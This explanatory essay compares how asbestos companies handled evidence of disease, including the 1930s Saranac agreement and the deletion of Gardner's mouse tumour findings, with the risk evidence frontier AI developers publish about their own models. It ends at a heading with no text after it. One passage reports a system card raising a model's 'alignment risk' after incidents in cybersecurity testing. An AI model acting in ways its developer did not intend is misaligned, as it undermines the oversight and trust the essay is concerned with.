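# Asbestos, industry-funded doubt, and what AI developers report about their own risks

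## Why compare asbestos with AI risk reporting?

Asbestos is the commercial name for a group of fibrous minerals that manufacturers put into roofing, pipes, insulation, brake linings and thousands of other products, mostly during the twentieth century. People who breathe the fibres can develop fatal diseases, usually decades later. Some asbestos companies learned of the danger early, kept findings from their workers and the public, and paid for research that helped keep the danger in dispute. Today a few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and also produce much of the evidence about how those systems could cause harm. Researchers and policy advisers have begun to ask whether the record of older industries is any guide to the AI industry.

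### A useful mineral with a delayed effect

IARC's *Asbestos (Chrysotile, Amosite, Crocidolite, Tremolite, Actinolite and Anthophyllite)* (2012), a review by the cancer research agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), counts six minerals as asbestos. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, belongs to the serpentine family, whose silicate units form sheets. The other five, including crocidolite (blue asbestos) and amosite (brown asbestos), are amphiboles, whose silicate units form double chains. Haz-Map, a reference work on hazardous substances, describes chrysotile fibres as curly and tangled into bundles, and amphibole fibres as straight and needle-like. Chrysotile accounted for more than 90% of twentieth-century asbestos use, and IARC's *About Asbestos* describes it as the only form still mined commercially. The distinction between the families became important because chrysotile's defenders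 argued that it was much safer than the amphiboles. IARC concluded that all six minerals cause cancer.

Buyers wanted asbestos because its fibres are strong, flexible enough to weave, and resistant to heat, chemicals and decay. Modern industrial use dates from about 1880, when mining began in the Quebec chrysotile fields. By the time use peaked, asbestos had more than 3,000 applications, according to IARC. Nearly all of it was mined after 1930. The world had mined somewhat less than 5 million tonnes in total by that year, and it produced an estimated 5.09 million tonnes in 1975 alone.

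The medical history of asbestos is mostly about three diseases. Asbestosis is scarring of the lungs caused by inhaled fibres. Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lung or abdomen, and asbestos is its main cause. The third disease, lung cancer, is harder to trace to asbestos in any one patient because smoking also causes it, and exposure to both raises the risk substantially. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) puts deaths from workplace exposure at more than 200,000 a year worldwide, over 70% of all deaths from work-related cancer.

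The time between asbestos exposure and disease, called latency, is usually several decades. *Prognosis and prognostic factors of patients with mesothelioma*, a study of 1,353 Dutch patients, found a median of 49 years from first exposure, with a range of 19 to 78. In South Korea, *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics* reported 33.7 years for mesothelioma and 40.1 for asbestos-related lung cancer, and *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea* found an average of about 45 years for asbestosis. Some of the variation probably reflects when each country began using asbestos heavily, since a country with fifty years of heavy use cannot yet have many patients with a latency of sixty.

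Such a long latency hides harm from almost everyone. The Dutch patients were 69 on average when diagnosed, so a typical one had first breathed the fibres at around 20. By 69 he has retired and may have had several employers, and his doctor has no particular reason to ask about his first job. The younger workers who fill his old factory look well. National statistics lag just as much. American consumption peaked in 1973, so a 49-year latency would put the resulting diagnoses around 2022. Only someone who followed the same workers for a long time, or examined them closely before they fell ill, could give early warning, and employers, their doctors and their insurers were best placed to do that.

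### What AI developers publish about risk

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best, while California's SB 53 goes by the computing power used in training (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

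AI developers usually publish a system card with each new model. It describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's "alignment risk", the risk that it acts in ways the company did not intend, as very low, though higher than for earlier models in the same line. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the system cards of five leading developers and found major differences in scope and depth.

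A safety framework is a developer's standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do if a model reaches a given threshold. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework.

Third-party evaluation is testing by a body outside the developer, usually with access that the developer grants. These evaluators are less independent than the term "third-party" implies. Brundage and colleagues found that when an assessment draws on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether it is published.

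Most of this material is self-reported risk evidence, meaning test results, incident reports and risk judgements that a developer produces about its own systems and releases by choice or because a law requires it. The developer sets the tests and interprets the results. It can still report unfavourable findings. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that in August it had raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity testing had left it less certain. But an outsider checking whether "low" was accurate would have to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of the evidence.

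### Who holds the evidence

With both asbestos and AI, the seller holds the best evidence of the hazard and profits if the hazard looks small. For AI, the first claim is fairly uncontroversial. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, states that frontier developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. The second claim is less certain, since a company can also attract customers and investors by describing its product as dangerously powerful.

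In their report, Bommasani and colleagues use oil and tobacco to show what can go wrong. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly presented such projections as speculative. The report does not suggest that AI companies have the same motives, and it notes that many of them have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. A shared incentive is a reason to look for misconduct, but it does not prove that any has occurred.

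*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) sorts the ways a firm can manage information about risk into four kinds and proposes remedies for them. The paper draws on tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, but the asbestos record also has an example of each kind. The examples here are from the 1930s and mostly involve Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan, two large American manufacturers.

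| Practice | What the firm does | An asbestos example | Where the same practice could occur in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Influences what research takes place, and how | In 1936 a group of companies agreed to sponsor research on asbestos dust, the Saranac experiments | The choice of which dangers to test for, and how hard to push the model |
| Information visibility | Controls what people inside and outside the firm can see | In 1935 officials of both manufacturers told the trade magazine *Asbestos* to print nothing about asbestosis | The choice of what goes into a system card |
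| Perceived credibility | Shapes how others interpret and trust the evidence | In 1934 officials of both manufacturers edited an insurance company doctor's article so that it played down the danger | The terms on which outside evaluators work and publish |
| Information acknowledgment | Avoids or limits recognition of the risk | In 1933 Johns-Manville settled eleven workers' asbestosis claims on condition that their lawyer bring no more | The judgement that a model has, or has not, reached a threshold |

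The categories overlap. The sponsors of the 1936 research also insisted on controlling the release of its results, which puts that agreement in the second row as well as the first. Not everything that fits a row is improper. A developer that withholds the details of a biological weapons test is controlling visibility, and most people would want it to. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for much deeper outside scrutiny, accept that many details bearing on safety are legitimately confidential. The categories identify where distortion can enter, but establishing that it did requires knowing what the firm knew, whom it withheld this from and why.

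### Suppression, doubt and delay

Accounts of industrial disease tend to follow the same story, in which companies hide the truth and people die while governments wait. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

Suppression means withholding an existing finding from publication or from the people at risk. To prove it, a historian or a court needs the finding, its date, and some evidence that someone who had the finding withheld it.

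Manufactured doubt means funding or promoting research and argument to make a well-supported finding look unsettled, even when that finding is widely published. Tobacco is the standard case. Bommasani and colleagues write that robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and that in 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while research they funded privately pointed the other way. It is difficult to prove that a company intended to create doubt, and sometimes also difficult to prove that the original finding was strong. A company that points out gaps in weak evidence may be right. That possibility deserves more weight for AI than for cigarettes, because the methods for measuring what a model can do are immature.

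Regulatory lag is the time between adequate published evidence of a harm and a binding rule that addresses it. Misconduct is one of several things that can lengthen it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and nobody hid it, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968, after years of debate and opposition from carmakers. As late as 1984, 65% of Americans in a *Washington Post* poll opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

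Because the lag is measured from publication, a finding that a company suppresses completely adds nothing to it, although the suppression may lead to more deaths than a delay that everyone can see. The length of the lag therefore doesn't show whether an industry behaved well or badly.

### Why asbestos, when most writers use tobacco

Most published comparisons between technology companies and older industries use tobacco. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compared "Big Tech" to "Big Tobacco" as a threat to academic integrity. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) added fossil fuels, and challenged readers to guess which quotations came from recent commentators on AI regulation and which came from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. Asbestos appears rarely and briefly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) mentions it once, alongside tobacco, as an industry that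 concealed and obfuscated research for decades. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has also compared AI to asbestos, because both are extremely useful, invisibly embedded everywhere and very hard to clean up. His comparison is about the difficulty of removal and doesn't depend on whether companies were honest.

In some respects asbestos is still a closer match for AI than tobacco is. Asbestos was useful, including for protecting people from fire, so regulators had a real benefit to weigh against the harm, whereas cigarettes offered little beyond the pleasure of smoking. Smokers also bought cigarettes themselves, while asbestos mostly injured workers, their families and the later occupants of buildings, who had not chosen it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's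 effects on society once companies have deployed it widely.

In other respects the comparison is poor. Asbestos harmed people through a fixed physical property, and it caused a cancer so characteristic that doctors could count the cases. AI models change from month to month, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Several of the worst outcomes that safety frameworks describe, such as a model helping someone release a biological weapon, are forecasts. A company could have worrying or reassuring test results about these outcomes without anyone yet knowing whether the results will prove correct.

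The comparison needs testing, and it could fail in several ways. AI developers may not have withheld anything important, or they may have withheld something important without affecting any rule. The disputed evidence may also be too weak for the word "suppression" to apply. The asbestos history needs testing too, starting with the dates of the findings, because a company cannot suppress a finding that nobody has made yet.

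## What was known about asbestos, and when?

According to a popular story, writers in Roman times already knew that asbestos made people ill. History Hit's *The Surprising Ancient Origins of Asbestos* gives the usual version, in which the Greek geographer Strabo recorded a lung sickness among slaves who wove asbestos, and Pliny the Elder, in the first century AD, described miners who covered their faces with animal bladder to keep the fibres out. *History of Medical Knowledge*, a timeline by Worthington & Caron, a law firm that represents mesothelioma patients, also starts with Pliny. If the story were true, people would have known about the danger some eighteen centuries before the modern asbestos industry began.

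Ross and Nolan (2003), in *History of asbestos discovery and use and asbestos-related disease*, conclude that no ancient writer knew what asbestos fibres did to the lungs. They report a computer search of all 37 books of Pliny's *Natural History* for the many ancient spellings of the word "asbestos". The search found three passages, and none of them, as Ross and Nolan describe them, concerns sick workers. Pliny writes about a fireproof cloth that he believed came from an Indian desert plant, compares a fireproof mineral to alum, and mentions iron-coloured asbestos from Arcadia. Strabo describes a stone from Carystus, in Greece, that people combed and wove like wool to make napkins, which they cleaned by throwing them into the fire.

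Claims that ancient writers described sick asbestos workers seem to come from passages about other minerals. The notes to the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* trace the bladder masks to Pliny's Book 33, where the workers are handling cinnabar, an ore of mercury. They trace Strabo's lung sickness to arsenic mines in Pontus, on the Black Sea. Kevin Browne and Robert Murray corrected the error about Pliny in *The Lancet* in 1990, but writers still repeat it. The podcast also argues that Roman labourers died too young for anyone to have noticed a disease with a latency of decades. That is true of mesothelioma but less persuasive for asbestosis, which can appear within ten years in very dusty work. A Roman weaver may well have had asbestosis, but there is no sign that anybody recorded it.

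### Warnings without numbers, 1898 to 1928

In Britain, the first published warning came from the women who inspected factories for the government. Their chief, Adelaide Anderson, listed asbestos in her report for 1898 as one of four dusty trades that her staff had watched because the danger to health was easy to demonstrate. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, quotes her description of one works where people sifted, mixed and carded the fibre by hand with no ventilation, although a machine could have done the work. Anderson's colleague, Miss Deane, added that the medical inspector, Thomas Legge, had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. She wrote that such dust had proved harmful where it hung in the air of a room.

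A careful reader could have concluded from that report that asbestos dust probably damaged the lungs and that employers ought to remove it, but not which disease it caused, how many people had it or whether it killed them. The warning was also easy to miss. Anderson's remarks on asbestos the following year took up less than six lines of a 536-page volume.

In 1906 H. Montague Murray, a doctor, told a government committee on compensation for industrial diseases about the post-mortem examination of an asbestos worker whose case dated from 1900. *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (Regan, 1971) gives the man's age as 33 and notes that his lungs contained asbestos particles and scar tissue. The examination found no tuberculosis, which was important because tuberculosis was common and also scars the lungs. A single case can show that a disease is possible but gives little indication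 of how common it is.

According to Regan, the Home Office, which was in charge of factory inspection, studied 40 asbestos workers in 1910 and 1911 and found no evidence of a serious hazard. In 1912 J. M. Beattie of Sheffield University exposed guinea pigs to asbestos dust for the department, which caused mild scarring. A further inquiry in 1917, which the department never published, found no new evidence.

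These results are less reassuring than they look. Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, counted 775 workers in several asbestos factories at the end of the 1920s. 483 had worked with asbestos for less than five years, and only 92 for ten years or more. The industry was even younger in 1910, so a survey of forty people then would probably have included very few who had breathed the dust long enough to become ill.

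*Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) describes a 1918 article in an American radiology journal that showed X-ray changes in 15 people who had worked with asbestos. According to the paper, American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon afterwards. The refusals are good evidence that insurers, who had money at stake, suspected a danger. They are weaker evidence of disease, because an insurer loses little business by turning away a small trade and may do so merely because it does not know the risk.

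Nellie Kershaw worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale, England. Her doctor diagnosed "asbestos poisoning" in 1922, and she died in 1924, aged 33, about twenty years after she first worked with asbestos. William Cooke testified at the inquest that asbestos particles were the primary cause of her lung scarring and her death. He published the case in the *British Medical Journal* that year and a longer paper, "Pulmonary asbestosis", in 1927. But Kershaw also had a chronic tuberculous infection, and Merewether and Price later remarked that the case against asbestos would have been stronger without it.

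In February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer told the factory inspectors about an asbestos worker in one of the city's hospitals who had severe lung scarring but no tuberculosis. The doctors could also rule out other dusts and infections. By then, readers of the medical journals had good reason to believe that asbestos could cause a distinct and fatal disease. But nobody knew what share of asbestos workers developed it, so thirty years after Anderson's report it was still possible to think that Kershaw and a few others had been unusually unlucky.

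Historians disagree about whether the hazard should have been recognised sooner. Morris Greenberg has argued that it was identifiable before 1900 and that the inspectors were slow. Bartrip replied that there was little evidence of a sick workforce before the mid-1920s. Some contemporary accounts support him. As late as 1929, W. Burton Wood, a chest specialist, could find no mention of asbestos in the standard works on lung disease. But Legge, the inspector with the microscope, wrote at the end of his life that opportunities for discovery and prevention "were badly missed".

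Bartrip seems right that the evidence was thin, but this was partly because so few people had collected any. By 1912 the government had its own inspectors' suspicions, a post-mortem result and an animal experiment, all of which suggested that asbestos was harmful. The evidence against this was a study of forty people.

### The 1930 survey

After the Glasgow case, the factory inspectors finally investigated asbestos. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector who had joined the year before, spent much of 1928 and 1929 examining asbestos workers. His colleague Charles Price, an engineer, studied how to remove the dust. Their joint report went to Parliament in March 1930, and anyone could buy it for one shilling and threepence.

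Merewether estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked every day in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. He examined 374 of them and excluded 11 who had earlier worked in quarries, coal mines or other dusty places that could have scarred their lungs. He took a full work and medical history from each of the remaining 363, avoiding leading questions about breathlessness, and examined their chests. He also had 133 of them X-rayed, partly as a check on his own judgement. He found definite scarring in 95 people, or 26.2%. Another 21 had what looked like early signs, and he left them out of his conclusions.

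| Years worked with asbestos | Number examined | Number with asbestosis | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Merewether said that the overall figure of 26.2% did not represent the whole industry, because he had deliberately chosen long-serving workers. There were so few of them that a random sample would have missed most. After correcting for this selection, he put the rate at slightly under one in eight of the whole workforce, and slightly under one in three of those with at least five years' service.

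The gradient in the table was much stronger evidence than more case reports would have been. If tuberculosis or some other common illness had caused the scarring, it should not have risen so steeply with years in the factory. Merewether checked whether age explained the rise and found that it did not. Asbestosis was also more common in dustier jobs. In carding, weaving and mattress making, about a third of workers had it after five to nine years. Among spinners, who worked in less dust, the rate did not become high until about the fifteenth year.

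The survey's largest weakness made the danger look smaller. All but one of the people Merewether examined were at work that day, so the count left out anyone who had died or become too breathless to do the job. He also had no comparison group from outside the industry, and relied on his own idea of a normal chest in a working-class adult. If he judged too harshly, he might have found too much disease, but it is hard to see how that would produce 0% in the first row and 81% in the last.

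Some of his conclusions were hopeful. He believed that workers had to inhale a certain minimum amount of dust before generalised scarring developed, and that energetic prevention would greatly reduce the disease within about ten years. He found no sign that chrysotile, crocidolite or amosite scarred the lungs more than the others. These views were reasonable on the evidence he had, but he was studying asbestosis, and a survey of people still at work could hardly have revealed cancers that take so long to develop. Britain introduced regulations on asbestos dust in 1931.

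Similar evidence soon came from the United States. Lemen and Landrigan describe a 1935 study of textile workers in which 87% of those with more than 15 years in the industry had X-ray changes in their lungs. Other studies were more reassuring. During the Second World War, investigators examined workers at four naval shipyards, found three cases of asbestosis among the men who insulated pipes, and concluded that the job was safe if dust stayed below a recommended limit. But most of the men had less than five years' exposure. Merewether had found no asbestosis among workers with so little exposure, even in factories where most long-serving workers were ill.

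### Lung cancer

Suspicion of a link between asbestos and cancer began with post-mortem examinations. In 1935 Kenneth Lynch and W. Atmar Smith in the United States reported lung cancer in a patient with asbestosis, and Roodhouse Gloyne reported the same combination in Britain. A reader at the time could reasonably have called this a coincidence, because two diseases sometimes occur in one person and doctors are more likely to report an unusual combination than an ordinary one.

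*Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a medical review, lists three German papers and one Austrian paper on asbestos and lung cancer from 1938. Martin Nordmann and Adolf Sorge estimated that around 12% of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer, and produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled chrysotile asbestos. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer compensable when it occurred with any degree of asbestosis. In America, Wilhelm Hueper, a toxicologist at the National Cancer Institute, put the share of autopsied asbestosis patients who had lung cancer at 17% to 20%.

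Nobody knew what to compare any of these percentages with. Autopsied patients are not typical of patients in general. Perhaps any badly scarred lung was prone to cancer, or perhaps pathologists searched asbestos workers' lungs more thoroughly than other people's.

In the factory inspectors' report for 1947, Merewether wrote that 13.2% of people who had died with asbestosis also had lung cancer. Among people who had died with silicosis, a similar scarring disease caused by silica dust, 1.32% did. Silicosis patients were a suitable comparison because they also had scarred lungs and a history of dusty manual work, and their deaths had attracted the same official attention. If scarring or careful examination by pathologists explained the cancers, the two percentages should have been close rather than differing tenfold.

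Merewether's figures covered only people who already had asbestosis, so they could not be used to estimate how common cancer was among asbestos workers as a whole. They also did not account for smoking or differences in age at death. After 1947, a careful reader should have thought a link between asbestos and cancer likely, but could still have asked for a study that began with a group of workers rather than with people who had died.

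Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist best known for his work on smoking and lung cancer, published that study in 1955 against the company's wishes. He followed 113 men who had spent at least 20 years in the dusty parts of the Turner Brothers asbestos factory in Rochdale, where Kershaw had worked. He compared the number who died with the number who would have died at the same death rates as other men in the country.

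He expected 15.4 deaths and found 39. He expected 0.8 lung cancers and found 11, all confirmed by microscopic examination. The group was small, but that matters little with so large an excess. If 0.8 was the right expectation, chance alone would produce 11 or more lung cancers in about one in a billion such studies.

Doll could not adjust for smoking because he did not have the men's smoking histories. Smoking is still a poor explanation for the result, because British men in general smoked heavily in those years and the expected figure already reflected that. Even a factory full of smokers would not have had fourteen times the national rate. A more serious limitation was that all 11 men with lung cancer also had asbestosis, so one could still believe that a factory clean enough to prevent asbestosis would also prevent the cancer.

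### Mesothelioma

Mesothelioma is so rare in people who have never been exposed to asbestos that even a small cluster raises suspicion of exposure. In 1960 J. Christopher Wagner and his colleagues in South Africa described 33 patients with the pleural (lung) form. All but one had a probable link to the crocidolite mines of the north-west Cape. The series stood out because some of the patients had had only slight contact with asbestos. Lemen and Landrigan note that 18 of the patients were born near the mines and two more arrived as infants. Eleven were women. Several patients had never worked in mining and seem to have breathed the fibres because they lived nearby.

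Wagner's study design was one of the weaker ones. He had a list of patients but no comparison group, and he had no count of the healthy people who had lived beside the same mines, so he could say nothing about an individual's risk. The rarity of the disease made up for much of this. If 33 people with a common illness had lived near a mine, that may only mean that many people live near mines. But most doctors never saw this tumour, so the same finding is very hard to put down to chance. The result also did not depend much on patients' memories, since people rarely misremember where they grew up.

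By 1963 Wagner had collected 120 cases. Doctors quickly accepted the role of crocidolite, and even critics of later asbestos research concede that he had shown it. But his patients had breathed one type of fibre in one region, so Americans and Canadians could still hope that chrysotile was different.

### Selikoff and the insulators' union

Irving Selikoff, a chest physician at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, had first seen asbestos disease in his practice in Paterson, New Jersey, near a plant that made asbestos insulation. In 1962 he asked the insulation workers' union to help with a study. Its members cut and fitted finished asbestos products in buildings and ships, but did not mine asbestos or manufacture the products. They often worked for many employers in turn, so no single company had a record of what happened to them.

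The union's membership rolls gave Selikoff and his colleagues the names of 632 men who had entered the trade in New York and New Jersey before 1943, and they traced these men through to the end of 1962. A man stayed on the rolls whether he kept working, fell ill, retired or died, so the study did not lose track of the sick, the problem that had limited Merewether in 1930. Even the newest of these men had joined about twenty years before the study period ended, which allowed time for cancers to appear.

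The results appeared in 1964. Forty-five of the men had died of lung cancer, compared with 6.6 expected from national death rates. Twelve had died of asbestosis and four of mesothelioma. Another American study from the same period had found 19 lung cancers among workers at a company that used several types of asbestos, compared with 5.61 expected, and two mesotheliomas, where none was expected. These findings made it difficult to argue that the cancers occurred only in old textile mills or South African mining towns. That October, Selikoff co-chaired a large conference on asbestos at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Lemen and Landrigan, industry representatives there agreed that the only way to prevent asbestos cancers was to stop using asbestos.

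Selikoff attracted fierce criticism, some of it anti-Semitic and much of it from people with an interest in the outcome. The historians Jock McCulloch and Geoffrey Tweedale have described an organised campaign to discredit him. Schachtman Law's *Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)*, by a lawyer who is openly hostile to him, collects the more substantial complaints:

- Selikoff and his co-authors did not disclose that the union had helped to fund the work, and Selikoff did not disclose in his papers that he testified for workers seeking compensation.
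- Union members knew what he was trying to show before he asked about their smoking, and had a financial motive to under-report it.
- In a 1972 comparison of doctors reading the same chest X-rays, he saw more asbestos-related abnormalities than other experts did.
- He told Congress in 1968 that all types of asbestos were equally potent, which in Schachtman's view drew attention away from crocidolite, the most dangerous.

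The complaint about disclosure is fair, since readers should know when a union has paid for a study, just as they should when a manufacturer has. But the main result of 1964 was a count of deaths, and neither generous readings of X-rays nor dishonest answers about cigarettes could have increased it. Smoking probably contributed to many of the lung cancers. Selikoff told the union's delegates in 1967 that he had yet to see lung cancer in an asbestos worker who did not smoke. But smoking does not explain a sevenfold excess over a national population that also smoked, and it does not cause mesothelioma.

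The criticism has more force against later claims by Selikoff and others. In 1965 he testified that asbestos had caused a man's colorectal cancer. Some forty years later, the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence that asbestos causes that disease suggestive but not sufficient. In 1981 Doll and Richard Peto disputed some high estimates of risk that others had based on the insulators. The dispute over fibre type is harder to settle. IARC's finding that all six asbestos minerals cause cancer supports Selikoff on the main point, but the minerals could still differ in potency, and Ross and Nolan are among those who regard chrysotile as much less dangerous than some of the amphiboles.

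### When each disease became hard to deny

Asbestos was known to cause asbestosis by 1930. In 1928 people could still reasonably doubt this, because there were few cases and tuberculosis was a possible explanation. Merewether's survey then showed that the disease became more common with years of service and with the amount of dust, and no one had a plausible alternative cause that would produce this pattern.

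The link between asbestos and lung cancer was established in 1955, though there is a respectable argument for an earlier year. The German government was convinced enough to pay compensation in 1943, and Merewether made a good comparison with silicosis. Anyone responsible for asbestos workers should have been worried by then. But in 1955 Doll became the first to start from a defined group of workers and count their causes of death, which removed the suspicion that the cancers reflected how doctors had selected their patients.

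In 1960 it became hard to deny that breathing crocidolite caused mesothelioma, and by 1964 it was hard to deny that tradesmen were getting the disease from handling ordinary asbestos products. The dispute about how much mesothelioma chrysotile causes on its own lasted much longer.

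## How were asbestos findings kept out of print?

In September 1935, five years after Merewether's survey, the editor of the American trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, whether it could print something about asbestosis. Simpson had asked the magazine to publish nothing on the subject, and it had complied. He wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". He added that if the magazine did run an article, it should use American data rather than English data.

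Lawyers for injured workers obtained these papers, which became known as the Sumner Simpson letters, some forty years later. The letters also show that Brown tried to influence an article by Anthony Lanza, a doctor at the Metropolitan Life insurance company who had surveyed asbestos workers. In December 1934 Brown asked Lanza to include everything favourable from the survey and to avoid making the unfavourable parts look darker than the facts justified.

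The letters are good evidence of what the executives wanted, but weaker evidence that anyone lost access to a finding. Merewether's report was on public sale, the magazine's readers were mostly people in the trade, and Lanza's article appeared in 1935. To keep a new finding out of print altogether, the companies needed some control over the scientists who made it, which they gained in 1936.

### The agreement with Saranac

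By the 1930s Leroy Gardner, director of the Saranac Laboratory in Saranac Lake, New York, was the leading American authority on what harmful dusts did to animals' lungs. In November 1936 nine companies, including Johns-Manville, Raybestos-Manhattan and Keasbey & Mattison, agreed to pay for his experiments on asbestos.

The podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, from a law firm that represents asbestos victims, puts the payment at about $5,000 a year. It quotes a clause making the results the "property of those advancing the required funds", with publication only if the companies thought it desirable. The podcast is not an ideal source for a contract, but the president of Keasbey & Mattison, one of the sponsors, later described the terms in nearly the same words, writing to Brown in October 1948 that a Saranac report was confidential and belonged to those who had advanced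 the money.

Much of the insider account comes from Gerrit Schepers, a South African doctor who spent three months at Saranac in 1949 and later became its director. Schepers (1995), in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries*, wrote that Gardner sent his findings to the sponsors in quarterly reports from 1932 to 1946 and did not publish them in journals because he did not have permission. This is slightly overstated, since Gardner did publish an article in 1942 on how the tissues of different animals react to chrysotile.

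The arrangement had a respectable purpose. According to Schepers, Gardner was to warn a sponsor as soon as a dust caused any reaction, so that the company could act. But the arrangement also let the companies decide whether to tell anyone else about the hazard.

Industry sponsorship also affected what Gardner could find. Owens-Illinois, a glass company, wanted to know whether its Kaylo insulation, which was 15% asbestos, was safe to breathe. Gardner planned to kill groups of animals every three months to see how quickly their lungs reacted. This left very few alive at the age when cancer was likely, so the experiment was never likely to produce a cancer finding that a sponsor would have to remove. Schepers published the results in 1955. He had seen abnormal growth in the animals' airways and suspected that it could lead to cancer, but he gave it a new, neutral name, "peribronchiolar adenomatoid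 epithelialization", because the study could not show whether the growth would persist after the dust stopped.

### Nine mice out of eleven

Gardner's main asbestos experiment ran from 1936 to 1942. Guinea pigs breathed long-fibre chrysotile for up to 34 months, and he exposed a small number of mice at the same time. He was not looking for cancer, but in 1943 he told Johns-Manville that 9 of 11 mice had developed tumours, about six times the rate he usually saw in the same kind of mouse without chrysotile exposure. The mice had no asbestosis, so scarring could not explain the tumours.

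Chance is a poor explanation for the result, even with only 11 mice. One-sixth of 81.8% is about 14%, so Gardner would have expected one or two mice with tumours. But that expected figure was weak, because he had kept no unexposed mice alongside the exposed ones and relied on his experience of mice in other experiments. His notes give ages or exposure times of 12 to 24 months for the 11 mice, and tumours become more common as mice grow old. If the mice in his other experiments had mostly died younger, age could account for part of the difference. The strain was also prone to tumours.

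Gardner knew this and applied to the National Cancer Institute, a US government body, for money to repeat the work with mice that rarely developed cancer and a control group living at the same time. According to the podcast, he asked for $10,000, twice what the companies paid in a year, and the institute turned him down in January 1944. That refusal probably did as much as any company decision to keep the question unanswered, since the asbestos companies would presumably not have owned results from a government grant. Schepers adds that the mention of cancer frightened the companies and they refused further involvement. Gardner drafted a plan for the new experiment anyway, but died in 1946 before he could carry it out.

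### What the sponsors wanted removed

Gardner left a long manuscript on asbestos. The laboratory's temporary director sent it to Kenneth Lynch, who in 1935 had reported one of the first lung cancers in an asbestosis patient. Schepers writes that Lynch recommended publishing it unchanged, and that the laboratory's board set aside money to do so as a memorial.

In September 1948 the laboratory, now under Arthur Vorwald, sent the sponsors a report called "Asbestos Pneumoconiosis" (pneumoconiosis is lung disease caused by dust). The report still had a paragraph headed "Neoplasm", meaning a tumour. Brown sent it round with his own comments and invited the other companies to discuss it over lunch in Johns-Manville's boardroom on 11 November. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* (2014), a study of company documents and trial testimony, notes that each copy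 was numbered and that the companies usually asked for drafts back.

The president of Keasbey & Mattison replied in writing before the lunch. He called the tumour experiments "inconclusive" and asked for the entire paragraph to be deleted. He also wanted the report to cover only animals and leave human asbestosis for a separate, later paper.

The president's scientific judgement was reasonable, and Gardner had thought much the same. But Gardner tried to repeat the inconclusive experiment, while the president wanted its result deleted. The president was also selective about which uncertain findings he objected to. In the same letter, he listed among the most significant parts of the report a passage calling it "more likely" that asbestosis came from mechanical irritation by long fibres. That theory was also tentative, but he did not ask for its removal.

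In a June 1950 draft of *Experimental Studies of Asbestosis*, Vorwald, Durkan and Pratt called their paper the first complete survey of the whole investigation. Schepers compared the version published in 1951 with Gardner's manuscript and found that it reproduced Gardner's descriptions almost word for word but did not mention the mouse tumours. This omission is much harder to defend in a paper described as complete than in one about scarring alone, where it would have been unremarkable because scientists often leave out weak results.

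This meets the test for suppression, because the finding dates from 1943, at least one sponsor asked in writing for its removal from the report, and the report was then published without it. It is less certain who made the final decision. Schepers tends to blame Vorwald, who he says was reluctant to release the cancer data and later spent almost three decades as an expert witness for asbestos companies. But the 1948 report still contained the tumour paragraph when it left Vorwald's laboratory, which suggests that the pressure to remove it came mainly from the sponsors.

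This case is useful when judging AI developers because the finding was preliminary, so withholding it is harder to condemn than hiding proof of harm. A careful scientist had good reasons to wait for a better experiment, and his sponsors had commercial reasons to want silence. Other scientists could not have told from the journals which of the two was responsible, because the difference appears only in what each did next.

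Nordmann and Sorge had published the idea that asbestos could cause tumours in mice in Germany, but science lost a second, independent result. When Reeves and colleagues surveyed the animal experiments in the early 1970s, they credited the first asbestos tumours to Nordmann and Sorge and the next to Lynch, who published a mouse study in 1957. They did not mention Gardner. Other laboratories also missed what Saranac had learned about technique. Schepers visited Lynch's department in 1962 and concluded that its mice had been breathing clumps of asbestos rather than separate fibres, which may be why Lynch could not reproduce the Saranac results.

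### The Quebec file

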